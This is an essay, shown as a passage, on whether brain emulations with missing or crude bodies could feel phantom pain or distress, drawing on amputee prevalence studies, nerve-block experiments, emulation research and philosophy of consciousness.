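# Phantom limb pain and deafferentation as models for body loss in brain emulations

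## Phantom limbs, deafferentation and brain emulation: the background

A phantom limb is an arm or leg that a person still feels after losing it. The American neurologist Silas Weir Mitchell, who had treated nerve injuries in the Civil War, coined the name in 1871. Phantoms are the best-known result of deafferentation, the loss of nerve signals from part of the body to the central nervous system. Its causes include amputation, spinal injuries, and diseases that destroy sensory fibres but leave the limb in place.

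Deafferentation is relevant to brain emulations, which are computer models that reproduce a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. An emulation might run with no simulated body, or with only a rough one. This seems like a very large amputation, so one might expect it to cause phantom sensations, perhaps painful ones. How far the comparison holds depends on where in the nervous system phantom sensations start.

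### From the skin to the cortex

When a touch deforms the skin of a fingertip, a nerve ending there fires. The ending belongs to a sensory neuron whose cell body sits in a dorsal root ganglion, a cluster of such cell bodies beside the spine that serves one segment of the body. One branch of the neuron runs to the finger and the other runs into the spinal cord. For touch and the sense of joint position, the spinal branch climbs the back of the cord on the same side, without a relay, to the lower brainstem. There it connects to a second neuron, whose fibre crosses to the opposite side and runs up to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. A third neuron carries the signal to the somatosensory cortex, a strip of the brain's surface under the crown of the head.

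Pain signals take a different path through the cord. They begin in nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to damaging heat, pressure or chemicals, and travel along thinner, slower fibres. The cell bodies sit in the same ganglia, but the signal passes to a second neuron almost as soon as it enters the cord, in a zone of grey matter called the dorsal horn. That neuron's fibre crosses to the other side of the cord within a segment or two and climbs to the thalamus, branching into the brainstem along the way. From the thalamus, some fibres go to the somatosensory cortex and others go to the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which lie deeper in the folds of the brain. Fibres also run down from the brainstem to the dorsal horn, where they strengthen or weaken pain signals before those signals reach the brain.

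The trigeminal nerve carries touch and pain signals from the face directly into the brainstem. The vagus nerve, which enters nearby, carries many of the signals for interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state.

Neighbouring parts of the body mostly send their signals to neighbouring patches of somatosensory cortex. This layout is the body map, and much of it survives the loss of a hand. It is distinct from the body schema, the brain's constantly updated model of the body's parts and position, which guides movement and draws on vision as well as touch.

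Amputation cuts the sensory route to the brain in the limb. Many of the ganglion cells survive, and their inner branches still reach the cord. Ectopic firing (impulses that start somewhere other than the normal sensory ending) can therefore still travel to the brain from the cut nerve or the ganglion. A violent pull on the arm can tear the nerve roots out of the cord, which severs the route between ganglion and cord. A spinal injury severs it higher up. An emulation of the brain alone would stop higher still, around the top of the cord and at the nerves of the head. The set of fibres where it stops is its boundary, and other software has to supply any signals that arrive there. The emulation would have a stump or ganglia only if somebody programmed them.

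### What amputees feel

One person can have phantom sensation, phantom limb pain and stump pain. Phantom sensation is any non-painful feeling that seems to come from a missing or disconnected body part, such as itching, warmth, or a sense that the fingers are curled. Phantom limb pain is pain felt in the missing limb. Stump pain (residual limb pain in the clinical literature) is pain in the part that remains. It has its own causes, such as infection, a badly fitting prosthesis, or a neuroma, which is a tangle of regrowing fibres at the end of a cut nerve.

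The usual estimate is that about six in ten amputees have phantom limb pain. *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain* (Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues, 2020) pooled 39 data sets covering 12,738 amputees and found a prevalence of 64%. Single studies ranged from under 30% to 85.6%. The four studies with the lowest risk of bias gave 63%, which is reassuring, although none of the 39 used a questionnaire properly validated for the purpose. Pain before the operation, stump pain and non-painful phantom sensations were all associated with a higher risk.

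Estimates of how common phantom limb pain is vary between samples. *Prevalence of postamputation pain and its subtypes* (Schwingler, Moman and colleagues, 2021) looked at people who had lost a leg, excluded studies of purely traumatic amputations, and found a rate of 53%. Limakatso and colleagues had also found a lower rate in developing countries (54%) than in developed ones (67%), but a later telephone survey in two South African provinces, *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain: a cross-sectional survey* (2024), found 72%. The pooled figure is a fair guide to the overall scale of the problem, but it doesn't reliably predict the rate in any particular group.

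Non-painful phantoms are about as common, at least after the loss of a leg. According to *Pain After Lower Limb Amputations* (2024), 66% of the 351 patients with data in a Heidelberg registry reported them. The rate rose with the level of amputation, from 46% after partial loss of a foot to all nine patients after loss of the leg at the hip. Pain does not seem to require a clear phantom. *The German adaptation of the Amputee Body Image Scale* (2025) gives three-month rates of 53.4% for awareness of the phantom and 53.9% for phantom pain. The difference is only one person in a sample of 191, but it means that at least one patient felt pain in a missing limb without otherwise being aware of it.

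The prevalence of stump pain varies most with the kind of amputation. Schwingler and colleagues found it in 32% of their leg amputees. List, Klieverik and colleagues (2025) found it in 58% of arm amputees, and painful neuromas in 22%, in *Prevalence of residual limb pain and neuromas after upper extremity amputation*. *A systematic review of the prevalence of postamputation and chronic neuropathic pain* gives a figure of 61% for military amputees, from studies that ranged from 22% to 92%.

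Kikkert, Johansen-Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Reaffirming the link between chronic phantom limb pain and maintained missing hand representation*, asked 27 people who had lost an arm or hand which descriptions on a list fitted their phantom pain. Of these, 63% chose stabbing, 59% tingling, just over half shooting pain, the same share electric current, and 41% burning.

Phantom limb pain often starts within days of amputation and tends to come in attacks. Its later course is less clear. Schwingler and colleagues compare two studies. In a Dutch group, the rate fell from 32% at six months to 27% at three and a half years. In a survey of American amputees, on average 26 years after amputation, the rate was 78% to 85%, and only about half of them reported any improvement.

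Many phantoms also change shape. In telescoping, the middle of the limb fades from awareness and the hand or foot seems to move closer to the body, until the fingers may feel attached to the stump or inside it. The physical limb is gone, so the change must be in how the nervous system represents it. Kikkert and colleagues found no significant difference in chronic pain between people with and without telescoping, but with 27 participants they could have missed a modest one.

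### Pain, unpleasantness and other distress

Pain has a sensory side, which covers where it is, how strong it is, and whether it burns or stabs, and an affective side, which is how much it bothers the person. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. Patients on morphine sometimes report that they still feel the pain but it no longer troubles them. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow damage to the insula, recognise a pinprick as painful but do not mind it. The somatosensory cortex contributes more to location and intensity, and the anterior cingulate and parts of the insula contribute more to unpleasantness, though the division is only rough.

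Breathlessness, nausea, thirst and panic are distressing without being pain, and each depends on its own signals. An emulation could in principle have no phantom pain and still be in a terrible state because it received no signals that it was breathing. Pain can also limit a person's life without ruining their adjustment to it. *Assessing Lower-Limb Prosthetic Users with the Trinity Amputation and Prosthesis Experience Scale-Revised* (2026) reports that, among 74 people, those with stump pain had more restricted activity than the others by their own account, but their psychosocial adjustment scores were not significantly different. The sample is small, so this is weak evidence that adjustment is unaffected.

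### Emulation and simulation

Software can behave like a person without being an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, researchers then at Oxford. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs, by any means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics. The 2025 paper's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent a plausible answer.

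The distinction between language models and emulations matters for pain. A language model trained on an amputee's diary would write about a burning hand because the diary describes one. That output would not be evidence that the model has the circuits that produce phantom pain in people. An emulation would contain those circuits, or some version of them, so the human evidence might apply to it.

How much detail an emulation needs is an open question. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, lists a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model has all of these.

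### How far emulation has got

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped its wiring about ten times. Zanichelli and colleagues report simulations that connect its nervous system to a body and an environment and reproduce basic behaviours. The best recordings capture only about half of its neurons at once, so modellers have to guess many of their models' settings.

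Most developments since that report have involved the fruit fly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord. A female map already existed. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the female map into a network of 172,433 simulated neurons and gave it a virtual body, without training any part of it. In October they reported that it reached 95% of 32 odour sources, compared with 18% for a version with shuffled wiring.

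A month later, Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt that loop and found that the navigation came from a hand-written rule that took a single number from the network. In his own runs, which used both maps, the simulated flies extended the proboscis to sugar and their legs resisted a push, but they could not coordinate six legs to walk or stay stable in flight without added controllers. So the wiring does produce reflexes, but whether it produces behavior as complex as finding food is disputed.

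Online demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games led some people to worry that the flies were being tortured. Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies" and that the virtual brains are not conscious. The first claim is well supported, because a wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. The claim that the virtual brains are not conscious is harder to establish.

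The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo (UEC, 2025) described a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its American partner, the Allen Institute, has shown the simulation in a resting state. The largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed by September 2025 was a cubic millimetre, so the simulation's wiring cannot be a copy of any one animal's. The Decoder reported that the startup Eon Systems plans to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years.

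Human models are further off. Schons describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China that included all 86 billion neurons and reproduced about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of real speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron several times fewer synapses than a real neuron has.

Two projects in the news in November 2026 are called "digital twins", but neither emulates a person at the level of neurons. *Nearly Seven Thousand "Digital Twin Brains" Successfully Built* (Zhang, 2026) covers models of 6,986 people, each made of 90 interconnected regions and tuned to match a brain scan. In the other project, Stanford researchers intend to train an AI model on roughly 14,000 hours of imaging from about 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). They expect data collection to take five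 years.

### A missing body and a crude one

An emulation can be "without a body" in two different senses. In the missing-body case, the boundary fibres carry no signals, so the emulated brain receives nothing about touch, joint position or heartbeat, and its motor commands don't reach a body.

A brain emulation that receives no input can still be active. When Minnick and colleagues started their simulated fly network with no activity, the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about smells, stayed silent. After a brief, weak input, about two thirds of them kept firing with no further input. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of these cells. The team traced the runaway activity to one class of connection and could remove it by weakening those connections, so it is probably a modelling error. Someone emulating a larger brain could make the same kind of error.

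In the crude-body case, signals arrive but are sparse, wrong or late. The virtual fly in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is an example. It has a handful of senses, and its designers chose the links between brain and body partly by hand. The brain and body exchange signals only every 15 milliseconds, which the company says may be too slow for some behaviours.

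An amputee fits neither case neatly. The missing hand no longer sends signals, but the cut nerve may be firing on its own, and the rest of the body sends signals as before. A person with a complete nerve block is closer to the missing-body case, though only in one arm and for a few hours. Someone who feels sick in a virtual reality headset is closer to the crude-body case, because they receive plenty of signals, but some conflict.

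## The argument that an emulation without a body would suffer

The comparison between a bodiless emulation and an amputee amounts to an argument with five premises:

1. A faithful emulation responds to its inputs as the original brain would.
2. A missing or crude body changes those inputs in the way that amputation or deafferentation does.
3. In people, that change causes pain or distress by itself, without any injury.
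4. The structures that produce the pain or distress are inside the emulation.
5. The emulation feels these states and does not merely compute them.

If all five are true, an emulation with a missing or crude body would suffer. If any is false, the argument fails, although the emulation could still suffer for some other reason, such as a modelling error that sets off its pain circuits.

### Phantom sensations, distress and pain

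"Suffer" is vague, and the argument could support any of three conclusions. The weakest is that the emulation would have phantom sensations, feeling arms and legs that were not being simulated, though it might be comfortable. A stronger one is that it would be in distress, for instance because it felt unable to breathe. The strongest is that it would be in pain, which requires its pain circuits to become active without signals from damaged tissue.

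This ranking reflects how much evidence each conclusion needs, not how bad each outcome would be. Constant suffocation is surely worse than a mild ache in a missing foot. Evidence for one conclusion may also give little support to the next. Non-painful phantoms are very common among amputees, which is some reason to expect them in an emulation but a much weaker reason to expect pain.

### Testing the premises about the body

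Premise 2, that a missing body resembles an amputation, depends on how much the cut nerve's own firing adds to the signals an amputee's brain receives, because a bodiless emulation has no such firing unless somebody programs it. Recordings would support the premise if they showed that the brain receives much the same signals after an amputation as during a complete nerve block. If the signals were very different, the emulation would have more in common with a patient under a nerve block than with an amputee.

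The high rate of phantom limb pain among amputees doesn't show that the loss of signals hurts by itself (premise 3), because amputees also have cut nerves. A better test is whether pain is common among people who have lost sensation without nerve damage. Distress needs a separate test, because a person might not mind a numb arm but still panic if the signals of breathing disappeared.

The most informative way to test where the pain-producing structures are (premise 4) is to block nerves at different levels. If numbing the stump or the dorsal root ganglion stops the phantom pain, the generator, where the activity felt as pain arises, is probably below the boundary of a brain-only emulation and so wouldn't be copied. If the pain continues despite a complete block of everything below that boundary, the generator is probably in the part that the emulation copies. A generator in the cut nerve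 would also undermine premise 3, because the injury would then be causing the pain.

### Would the emulation respond as the brain did?

Premise 1 looks true by definition, because a faithful emulation is one that responds as the original would. It is harder to see how anyone would know that an emulation without a body was faithful.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish being an emulation from being a faithful one, so a model can meet their minimum standard for an emulation and still predict the brain's activity badly. They also point out that recordings of a brain's ordinary activity often don't provide enough information to determine a model's settings. Two emulations could therefore match someone's brain equally well with a body attached but behave differently without one. The recordings used to tune them would all come from a brain with a body.

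Whether an emulation would suffer also depends on how much its connections can change. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by their plasticity, from fixed connections to connections that grow and disappear. An emulation with fixed connections could show the immediate effects of losing a body, but not effects that take weeks of rewiring in a real brain. That might spare it some kinds of pain, but also prevent it from ever getting used to the loss of its body.

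Wiring diagrams leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* (2022) explains that these chemicals affect every neuron and synapse in the roundworm *C. elegans*. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can quickly make a person calm or excited, probably without altering the wiring. An emulation built from wiring alone might therefore get the location of a pain right but make it more or less unpleasant than it would be in the original brain.

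Researchers could test premise 1 directly by emulating a small animal, removing its simulated inputs, and comparing the result with recordings from a living animal under a nerve block. A close match across several kinds of loss would be good evidence for the premise, but current fly models are too incomplete for this test. The premise is reasonable for an ideal emulation but much less secure for the first emulations, which are also the most likely to have crude bodies.

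### Would it feel anything?

Functionalists hold that a state is a pain because of the role it plays. Damage usually causes it, and it leads to wincing, avoidance and complaint. On this view the material doesn't matter, so an emulation whose states played the same role would be in pain. The usual objection is that a simulated pain should hurt nobody, just as a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet.

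Kanai and Ma (*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, 2026) reply that calling an emulation a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious. A film of a brain isn't conscious, but a computer running an emulation has real physical states that cause one another, and these might share the brain's organisation.

It is hard to say what counts as the same organisation. Kanai and Ma think that matching inputs and outputs is not enough, and they use a toy system to show why. It has two variables, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and its output is x. At every step x takes the old value of y, while y takes the old value of x, flipped if the input is 1. An engineer could build this as a circuit with two memory cells, as a long chain of gates with separate parts for each time step, or as a giant table that lists the right output for every history of inputs. All three would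 give the same outputs for the same inputs, at least until the chain ran out of steps.

Suppose someone intervenes to hold y at 0. From then on, the two-cell circuit's behaviour changes exactly as the original's would. In the chain, no single part plays the role of y over time, and in the table no part plays it at all. Kanai and Ma therefore count two systems as having the same organisation only if they respond alike both to inputs and to this kind of internal interference. They then prove that any conscious property that depends purely on organisation in this sense is the same in both systems. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. The argument relies on the assumption that consciousness depends on organisation, which they do not claim to establish.

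If feeling depends on the brain alone, a bodiless emulation would feel what the person would feel if their brain were cut off from everything below the boundary. Their result doesn't imply that it would feel what the person felt in ordinary life, because that person had a body. No one's brain has been cut off so completely, so the clinical cases are the nearest substitute.

Kanai and Ma also appeal to a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. It can be applied to pain by imagining a person with a toothache whose neurons are replaced, one at a time, with chips that do the same job. The person would keep complaining throughout. If the pain faded along the way, the person would have failed to notice, which is hard to believe.

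The neuroscientist Anil Seth disagrees with the functionalists. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and challenges the assumption that computation is enough for it. The podcast Within Reason gave one version of the worry in its introduction to an interview with Seth, saying that a complete simulation of a brain would have to include its metabolism, which may not be possible in silicon. However, according to a commentary, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, Seth is open to consciousness in AI systems that are "in some relevant sense alive".

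Kanai and Ma answer that anyone who thinks living matter is essential should explain what it contributes. If another material could make the same contribution, living matter isn't essential. They accept that if nothing else could, the emulation would fail to match the brain in the way that matters.

Integrated information theory presents a different problem because it holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. Some of its defenders argue that an ordinary computer could perfectly simulate another system without sharing its experience. If they are right, a computer could emulate a brain in agony without anyone being in agony. Kanai and Ma concede that this conclusion depends heavily on the theory's assumption that a system can be conscious at only one scale.

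Mandelbaum compares three other accounts of what makes a state conscious. On the first, a state is conscious when the person has a further thought about it. On the second, it is conscious when it is available to many processes, such as reasoning and speech. An emulation could satisfy either of these fairly easily. The third account ties consciousness to the particular biology of neurons. Mandelbaum doubts one of the main arguments for this account but still considers the account a serious possibility.

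It is hard to say what evidence would show which of these views is right. Sandberg suggested to Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that researchers may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. Its answer would be very useful for testing the first four premises, but much weaker evidence for the fifth, because the same chain of causes would lead a faithful emulation of a person to report pain whether or not it felt any. A functionalist can reply that we rely on the same sort of evidence with other people. But other people also share our biology, and whether that matters is what is in dispute.

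Neither side has a decisive argument. Functionalists can fairly ask critics to name the missing ingredient, but they also need to explain which organisation is sufficient, and Kanai and Ma leave open even the scale at which to look for it. Studies of amputees can't settle this, because whatever they suggest about an emulation's feelings depends on premise 5.

### If feeling needs a body

Some views hold that a body is part of what makes experience possible. If so, an emulation without one would feel nothing, and so it couldn't have phantom pain. Mandelbaum notes that on such views even a brain in a vat would not be enough for thought. He considers this a small obstacle to emulation, because supplying simulated senses, muscles and objects would be far easier than copying the brain. Kanai and Ma similarly respond that if the body and its surroundings are part of the relevant organisation, the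 emulation has to include them.

On these views, an emulation with no body would be safe from suffering, but a programmer who gave it a crude body out of kindness might make suffering possible.

Clinical evidence can't easily refute the view that experience requires a living body, because every patient who has lost a limb or its sensation still has one, with blood carrying oxygen and hormones to the brain. But if a mind needs a body only to develop, an emulation of an adult would already have the effects of that development in its connections, and it could feel pain without a body. Until someone can rule this out, it would be unwise to assume that an emulation without a body can't feel pain.

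A person can also value having a body without thinking that consciousness requires one. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a researcher interviewed in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, accepts that a very detailed brain simulation could in theory be conscious. But she objects that if she existed only as thoughts on a computer, she wouldn't be alive in a meaningful sense.

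### Who has raised the worry

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed the principle of analogy for judging the treatment of virtual animals. It is the best-known guidance on the welfare of emulations. As BioEdge reports it, the principle is to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original. In Sandberg's example, if it is cruel to pinch a real mouse's tail, pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail involves the same cruel impulse. He told Live Science that this was a "better safe than sorry" strategy, and suggested virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain systems. He also warned that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after.

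The mouse in that example has a tail. Applying the principle to a mouse with no body means asking how a real mouse would fare if it lost every signal from its body, then assuming that the emulation could fare equally badly. The principle therefore covers premise 5 with a cautious assumption, but researchers still have to find out whether losing those signals hurts and where any pain arises.

Four other discussions of emulation come close to this question, but none of them develops the analogy with phantom pain.

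Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that an uploaded person would still need a body, human-like or otherwise. Their main reason is that the brain has no clean division between the areas that handle the body and those that handle abstract thought. This shows that thinking depends on the brain areas that handle the body, but not that it depends on having a body, since an emulation without a body would still include those areas.

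Their remarks on inadequate bodies are more useful. A sparse or delayed connection to an avatar (a robotic or virtual body) spoils the sense of being present in it, and they suggest that someone with primitive tools for acting on the world might feel "a type of claustrophobia". An inadequate body would then cause distress without pain. But they also think people adapt to new bodies very quickly. When experimenters threaten a remotely operated robot, for example by holding it over a cliff, the operator's skin response resembles the response to a threat to the operator's own body. This is encouraging, but the operators' own bodies were still sending signals as usual.

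Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, supposes that there are ways to limit the suffering of emulations and asks what would still be wrong with creating them. He answers that they would be extremely vulnerable. He starts from a definition on which person A is vulnerable to person B if A needs something to flourish and can get it only from B, who is free to withhold it. Signals from a body fit this definition well, because an emulation could get them only from whoever ran its software.

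Chomanski proposes relying on competition between protection firms, which emulations would pay from their own earnings and could leave for another firm if the first one failed them. This could work for an emulation that could hold a job, but it wouldn't help one that was in agony from its first second or had no working outputs with which to complain. Chomanski expects the scheme to fail for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, and suggests letting people sue on their behalf.

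Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma by trial and error. Before she can think coherently, she goes through a long stage resembling dreaming or psychosis, in which she plausibly has sensations and emotions. If real development went the same way, the versions with the worst bodies might be the least able to report a problem.

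Heft (2023), in *Virtual Embodiment*, comes closest to an argument from phantom limbs. Heft starts from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that amputees have a phantom limb because they are still engaged with a world that calls for one. An amputee who sees a can on the desk, for example, feels the missing arm as ready to reach for it. Heft extends this to the whole body. Someone who entered a virtual world completely would acquire a "phantom body" suited to that world, and so would an emulation.

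Heft treats the phantom body as a way of being at home in a virtual world and doesn't discuss whether it could hurt. He also deliberately sets aside any memory of the earlier body. This is a large omission for the question of suffering, because an emulation of an adult would start with a body map and a body schema formed over decades in a particular body.

Heft cites Merleau-Ponty's claim that a phantom limb is partly physical, because cutting the sensory pathways to the brain makes it disappear. If cutting these pathways generally had that effect, it would be strong evidence against premise 4, since all the pathways from the limbs end at the emulation's boundary when only the brain is emulated.

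## Where phantom limb pain is generated after amputation

Anaesthetists can test Merleau-Ponty's claim by blocking a sensory pathway for a few hours with a local anaesthetic. The results bear on several rival theories of where phantom limb pain starts.

### The rival theories

One theory is that phantom limb pain is generated in the neuromas at the end of the cut nerve. Tapping a neuroma can cause a pain like an electric shock in the missing foot. *Microelectrode recordings from transected nerves in amputees with phantom limb pain* (Nyström and Hagbarth, 1981) reports spontaneous firing in the nerves of two amputees. Tapping their neuromas increased the firing and worsened the phantom pain. Injecting the neuromas with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, abolished the response to tapping, but the background firing continued, so some of it must have started elsewhere.

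Phantom limb pain is most likely generated in the dorsal root ganglion (DRG). Haim-Moshe Adahan, a pain specialist, describes the animal evidence in *Silencing phantom limb pain by silencing the DRG*, an article for the International Association for the Study of Pain. After a rat's nerve is cut, the cell bodies in the ganglion are quiet at first. About two weeks later they begin to fire in bursts, around the time the rat starts to behave as if in pain. Very dilute lidocaine stops the bursts but lets normal signals through.

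Other theories concern the spinal cord. A barrage of signals from an injured nerve can sensitise the dorsal horn, so that it amplifies pain signals and lets ordinary touch signals cause pain. The brainstem may also inhibit the dorsal horn less once signals from the limb stop. The cord could be only amplifying signals that start elsewhere, but dorsal horn neurons can also fire in bursts on their own.

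For about two decades, the most influential theory was that phantom limb pain arises in the somatosensory cortex, which contains a map of the body. After the loss of an arm, the hand's area of this map stops receiving input from the hand. According to the theory, signals from body parts mapped nearby, such as the lips, take over the area, and the brain misreads these signals as pain in the hand. It is not obvious why misplaced touch signals should hurt, since electrical stimulation of this cortex does not normally cause pain.

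The Canadian psychologist Ronald Melzack proposed a much larger network, the neuromatrix, which links the thalamus, the cortex and regions involved in emotion. He thought it was largely inborn and could produce the experience of having a body without any input. In his theory, the network's output becomes abnormal when the limb's signals stop, and the person may feel burning. The person may also feel cramping when the network sends increasingly strong commands to a limb that doesn't move. If Melzack was right, a bodiless emulation would be at serious risk of pain, because it would contain the whole network but receive none of its usual input. The theory is difficult to test because it doesn't specify what the abnormal output looks like.

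According to a narrower theory, the pain comes from a mismatch between movement commands and sensory feedback. The brain sends a command to open the missing hand and predicts how that will feel, but the expected feedback never arrives. This conflict would cause pain roughly as a conflict between vision and balance causes nausea. Experiments that create such conflicts in healthy people make some of them uncomfortable, but it is doubtful whether they cause real pain.

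Max Ortiz-Catalan, who researches artificial limbs, offers a theory called stochastic entanglement. The circuits that used to move and sense the limb are used little after an amputation, so their activity becomes more random. Sometimes they fire at the same time as pain circuits by chance. Neurons that fire together tend to strengthen their connections, so activity in the limb's circuits may eventually set off pain. Chance could explain why one amputee has severe pain and another with the same injury has none. An emulation with fixed connections couldn't develop pain in this way.

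These theories make different predictions about a block that stops every signal from the limb.

| Theory | Where the pain starts | Part of a brain-only emulation? | Effect of a complete block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromas | Cut end of the nerve | No | Pain stops |
| Ganglion firing | Dorsal root ganglia | No | Pain stops if the block reaches the ganglia |
| Spinal sensitisation | Dorsal horn | No | Pain stops if the cord only amplifies, but continues if it fires by itself |
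| Cortical takeover | Somatosensory cortex | Yes | Pain continues |
| Neuromatrix | Network across the brain | Yes | Pain continues or worsens |
| Sensory-motor mismatch | Circuits comparing commands with feedback | Yes | Pain continues or worsens |
| Stochastic entanglement | Links between limb and pain circuits | Mostly | Pain continues |

### Blocks in 31 leg amputees

Vaso, Adahan and colleagues (2014) ran the most detailed test, reported in *Peripheral nervous system origin of phantom limb pain*. They treated 31 people who had lost all or part of a leg or foot, 16 in Tirana, Albania, and 15 near Tel Aviv.

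Eleven of the Tirana patients had a spinal block, an injection of lidocaine into the fluid around the nerve roots in the lower back. It made both legs numb and weak. Phantom pain, which had averaged 7.1 out of 10, disappeared in all eleven, usually within five to ten minutes. Non-painful phantom sensations disappeared too, except in one woman. Tapping her neuromas still produced a sensation, so her block was probably incomplete. The phantoms generally began to return after two or three hours, as the patients regained control of their legs.

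Thirteen patients in Tirana, eight of whom had also had the spinal block, received a lidocaine injection beside a single ganglion. Phantom pain disappeared in eleven patients and fell by an estimated 60% and 90% in the other two.

The team tried to rule out a placebo effect. They sometimes told a patient that a pain-relieving injection was coming and then withheld it. They also injected saline and a contrast dye before the lidocaine, and usually hid the timing and contents of each injection from the patient. Patients almost never reported a change until they received the lidocaine.

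One patient, a man from Kosovo, had lost his right foot to a land mine 11 years earlier. His phantom big toe felt tightly bound, while the other four toes were painless and he could move them. A sham injection had no effect, and neither did saline or dye. The team then secretly injected lidocaine at one ganglion. Within two minutes most of the tightness had gone, and soon he couldn't feel the big toe at all. He could still feel the other toes until the team treated the next ganglion up, about half an hour later.

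Another patient had lost both legs. Lidocaine injected on the right side removed the pain in his right phantom but not his left. A week later, an injection on the left side removed the pain in his left phantom but not his right. If the drug had acted through his bloodstream or spread to the spinal cord, it should have affected both legs each time. This is probably the study's best single piece of evidence, because neither expectation nor a general effect on the brain easily explains it.

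The team used dosage to test whether the pain came from the ganglia or the neuromas. Blocking a signal travelling along a nerve takes a strong solution, but a far weaker one can stop a ganglion cell from starting a signal. The patients near Tel Aviv received 0.3% lidocaine, compared with 1% to 2% in Tirana. Ten of the 15 lost their phantom pain completely, four reported reductions of 75% to 95%, and one reported 50%. Their stumps weren't numb, and they could walk on their prostheses almost immediately. Vaso and colleagues concluded that signals from the stump still got through and that the ganglia were the main source of the phantom pain.

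They also tried blocking the nerves further from the spine. Numbing a main leg nerve in two patients, and the neuromas in two, barely changed their phantoms, although injections nearer the spine worked in the same people.

The evidence that phantom pain comes from the ganglia rather than the neuromas is weaker than the evidence that it comes from somewhere outside the brain and spinal cord. Dilute anaesthetic can affect thin pain fibres more than the thicker fibres that carry touch, so a stump that still has feeling may be sending fewer pain signals. The injections near Tel Aviv also contained a steroid, and nobody there received saline for comparison. Two of the Tirana patients had phantom pain five and seven days after amputation, well before the two weeks that rat ganglia take to start firing. Human ganglia may be faster, or early pain may come from the cut nerve. The difference doesn't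 matter for a brain-only emulation, which would contain neither ganglia nor neuromas.

Vaso and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomly assign any patients to receive only placebo, and that the medical staff knew what they were injecting. They also excluded people with severe stump pain and studied no arm amputees.

### Objections and contrary cases

Martin Diers, a psychologist at the same German institute as Herta Flor, the best-known defender of the cortical theory, replied in IASP's *Phantom limb pain*. He pointed to earlier work showing that amputees without phantom pain can also have spontaneous nerve signals. If so, the signals may be necessary for pain, but something else, possibly in the spinal cord or brain, must also determine who feels it. Diers and his colleagues suggested that noise from damaged pain fibres might cause both the pain and the changes in the cortex.

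This is a good objection to the idea that nerve firing explains everything. It is weaker against the narrower claim that phantom pain stops when the firing can't reach the brain, which is the claim that matters for an emulation.

An older experiment challenges that claim too. Niels Birbaumer and colleagues (1997) numbed the arm nerves of six amputees with phantom pain. Three of them lost the pain, and their cortical maps rapidly returned to a more normal layout. This result is awkward for the cortical theory, because a map that reverts so quickly can't depend on new wiring and probably depends on signals from the nerve. In the other three, neither the pain nor the map changed. Their pain could have come from the brain, but the anaesthetic went in near the armpit, so their ganglia could still have been sending signals to the spinal cord. Kikkert and colleagues add that thin pain fibres are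 hard to block completely.

A nerve block occasionally seems to cause phantom pain. *Development of Phantom Limb Pain after Femoral Nerve Block* (Siddiqui, Sifonios and colleagues, 2014) describes a 29-year-old man who had lost his left leg above the knee two weeks earlier and had felt no phantom. Immediately after an anaesthetic injection around the femoral nerve, at the front of the thigh, he felt a pulsing pain that shot from the stump to the missing heel. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that normal signals from the femoral nerve had been restraining the effects of the cut sciatic nerve, which serves most of the lower leg and wasn't blocked.

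If that is right, removing signals can bring on pain, but only because another nerve is still firing. Siddiqui and colleagues also cite phantom pain after spinal anaesthesia, which is harder to explain this way because a complete spinal block should silence both nerves. Vaso and colleagues call such cases rare and suspect that the injection briefly excited the ganglia or the cord, for instance because the fluid was cold. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. A well-documented case of phantom pain that began under a complete block and lasted as long as the block did would be strong evidence that the cord or brain can generate the pain.

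Some evidence also suggests that signals from healthy parts of the body affect phantom pain. *Phantom limb pain relief by contralateral myofascial injection with local anaesthetic* reports relief in a tiny double-blind trial of eight leg amputees, who received small injections in tender muscles on the opposite side. The two sides of the body share no peripheral nerves, so any real effect must pass through the spinal cord or brain.

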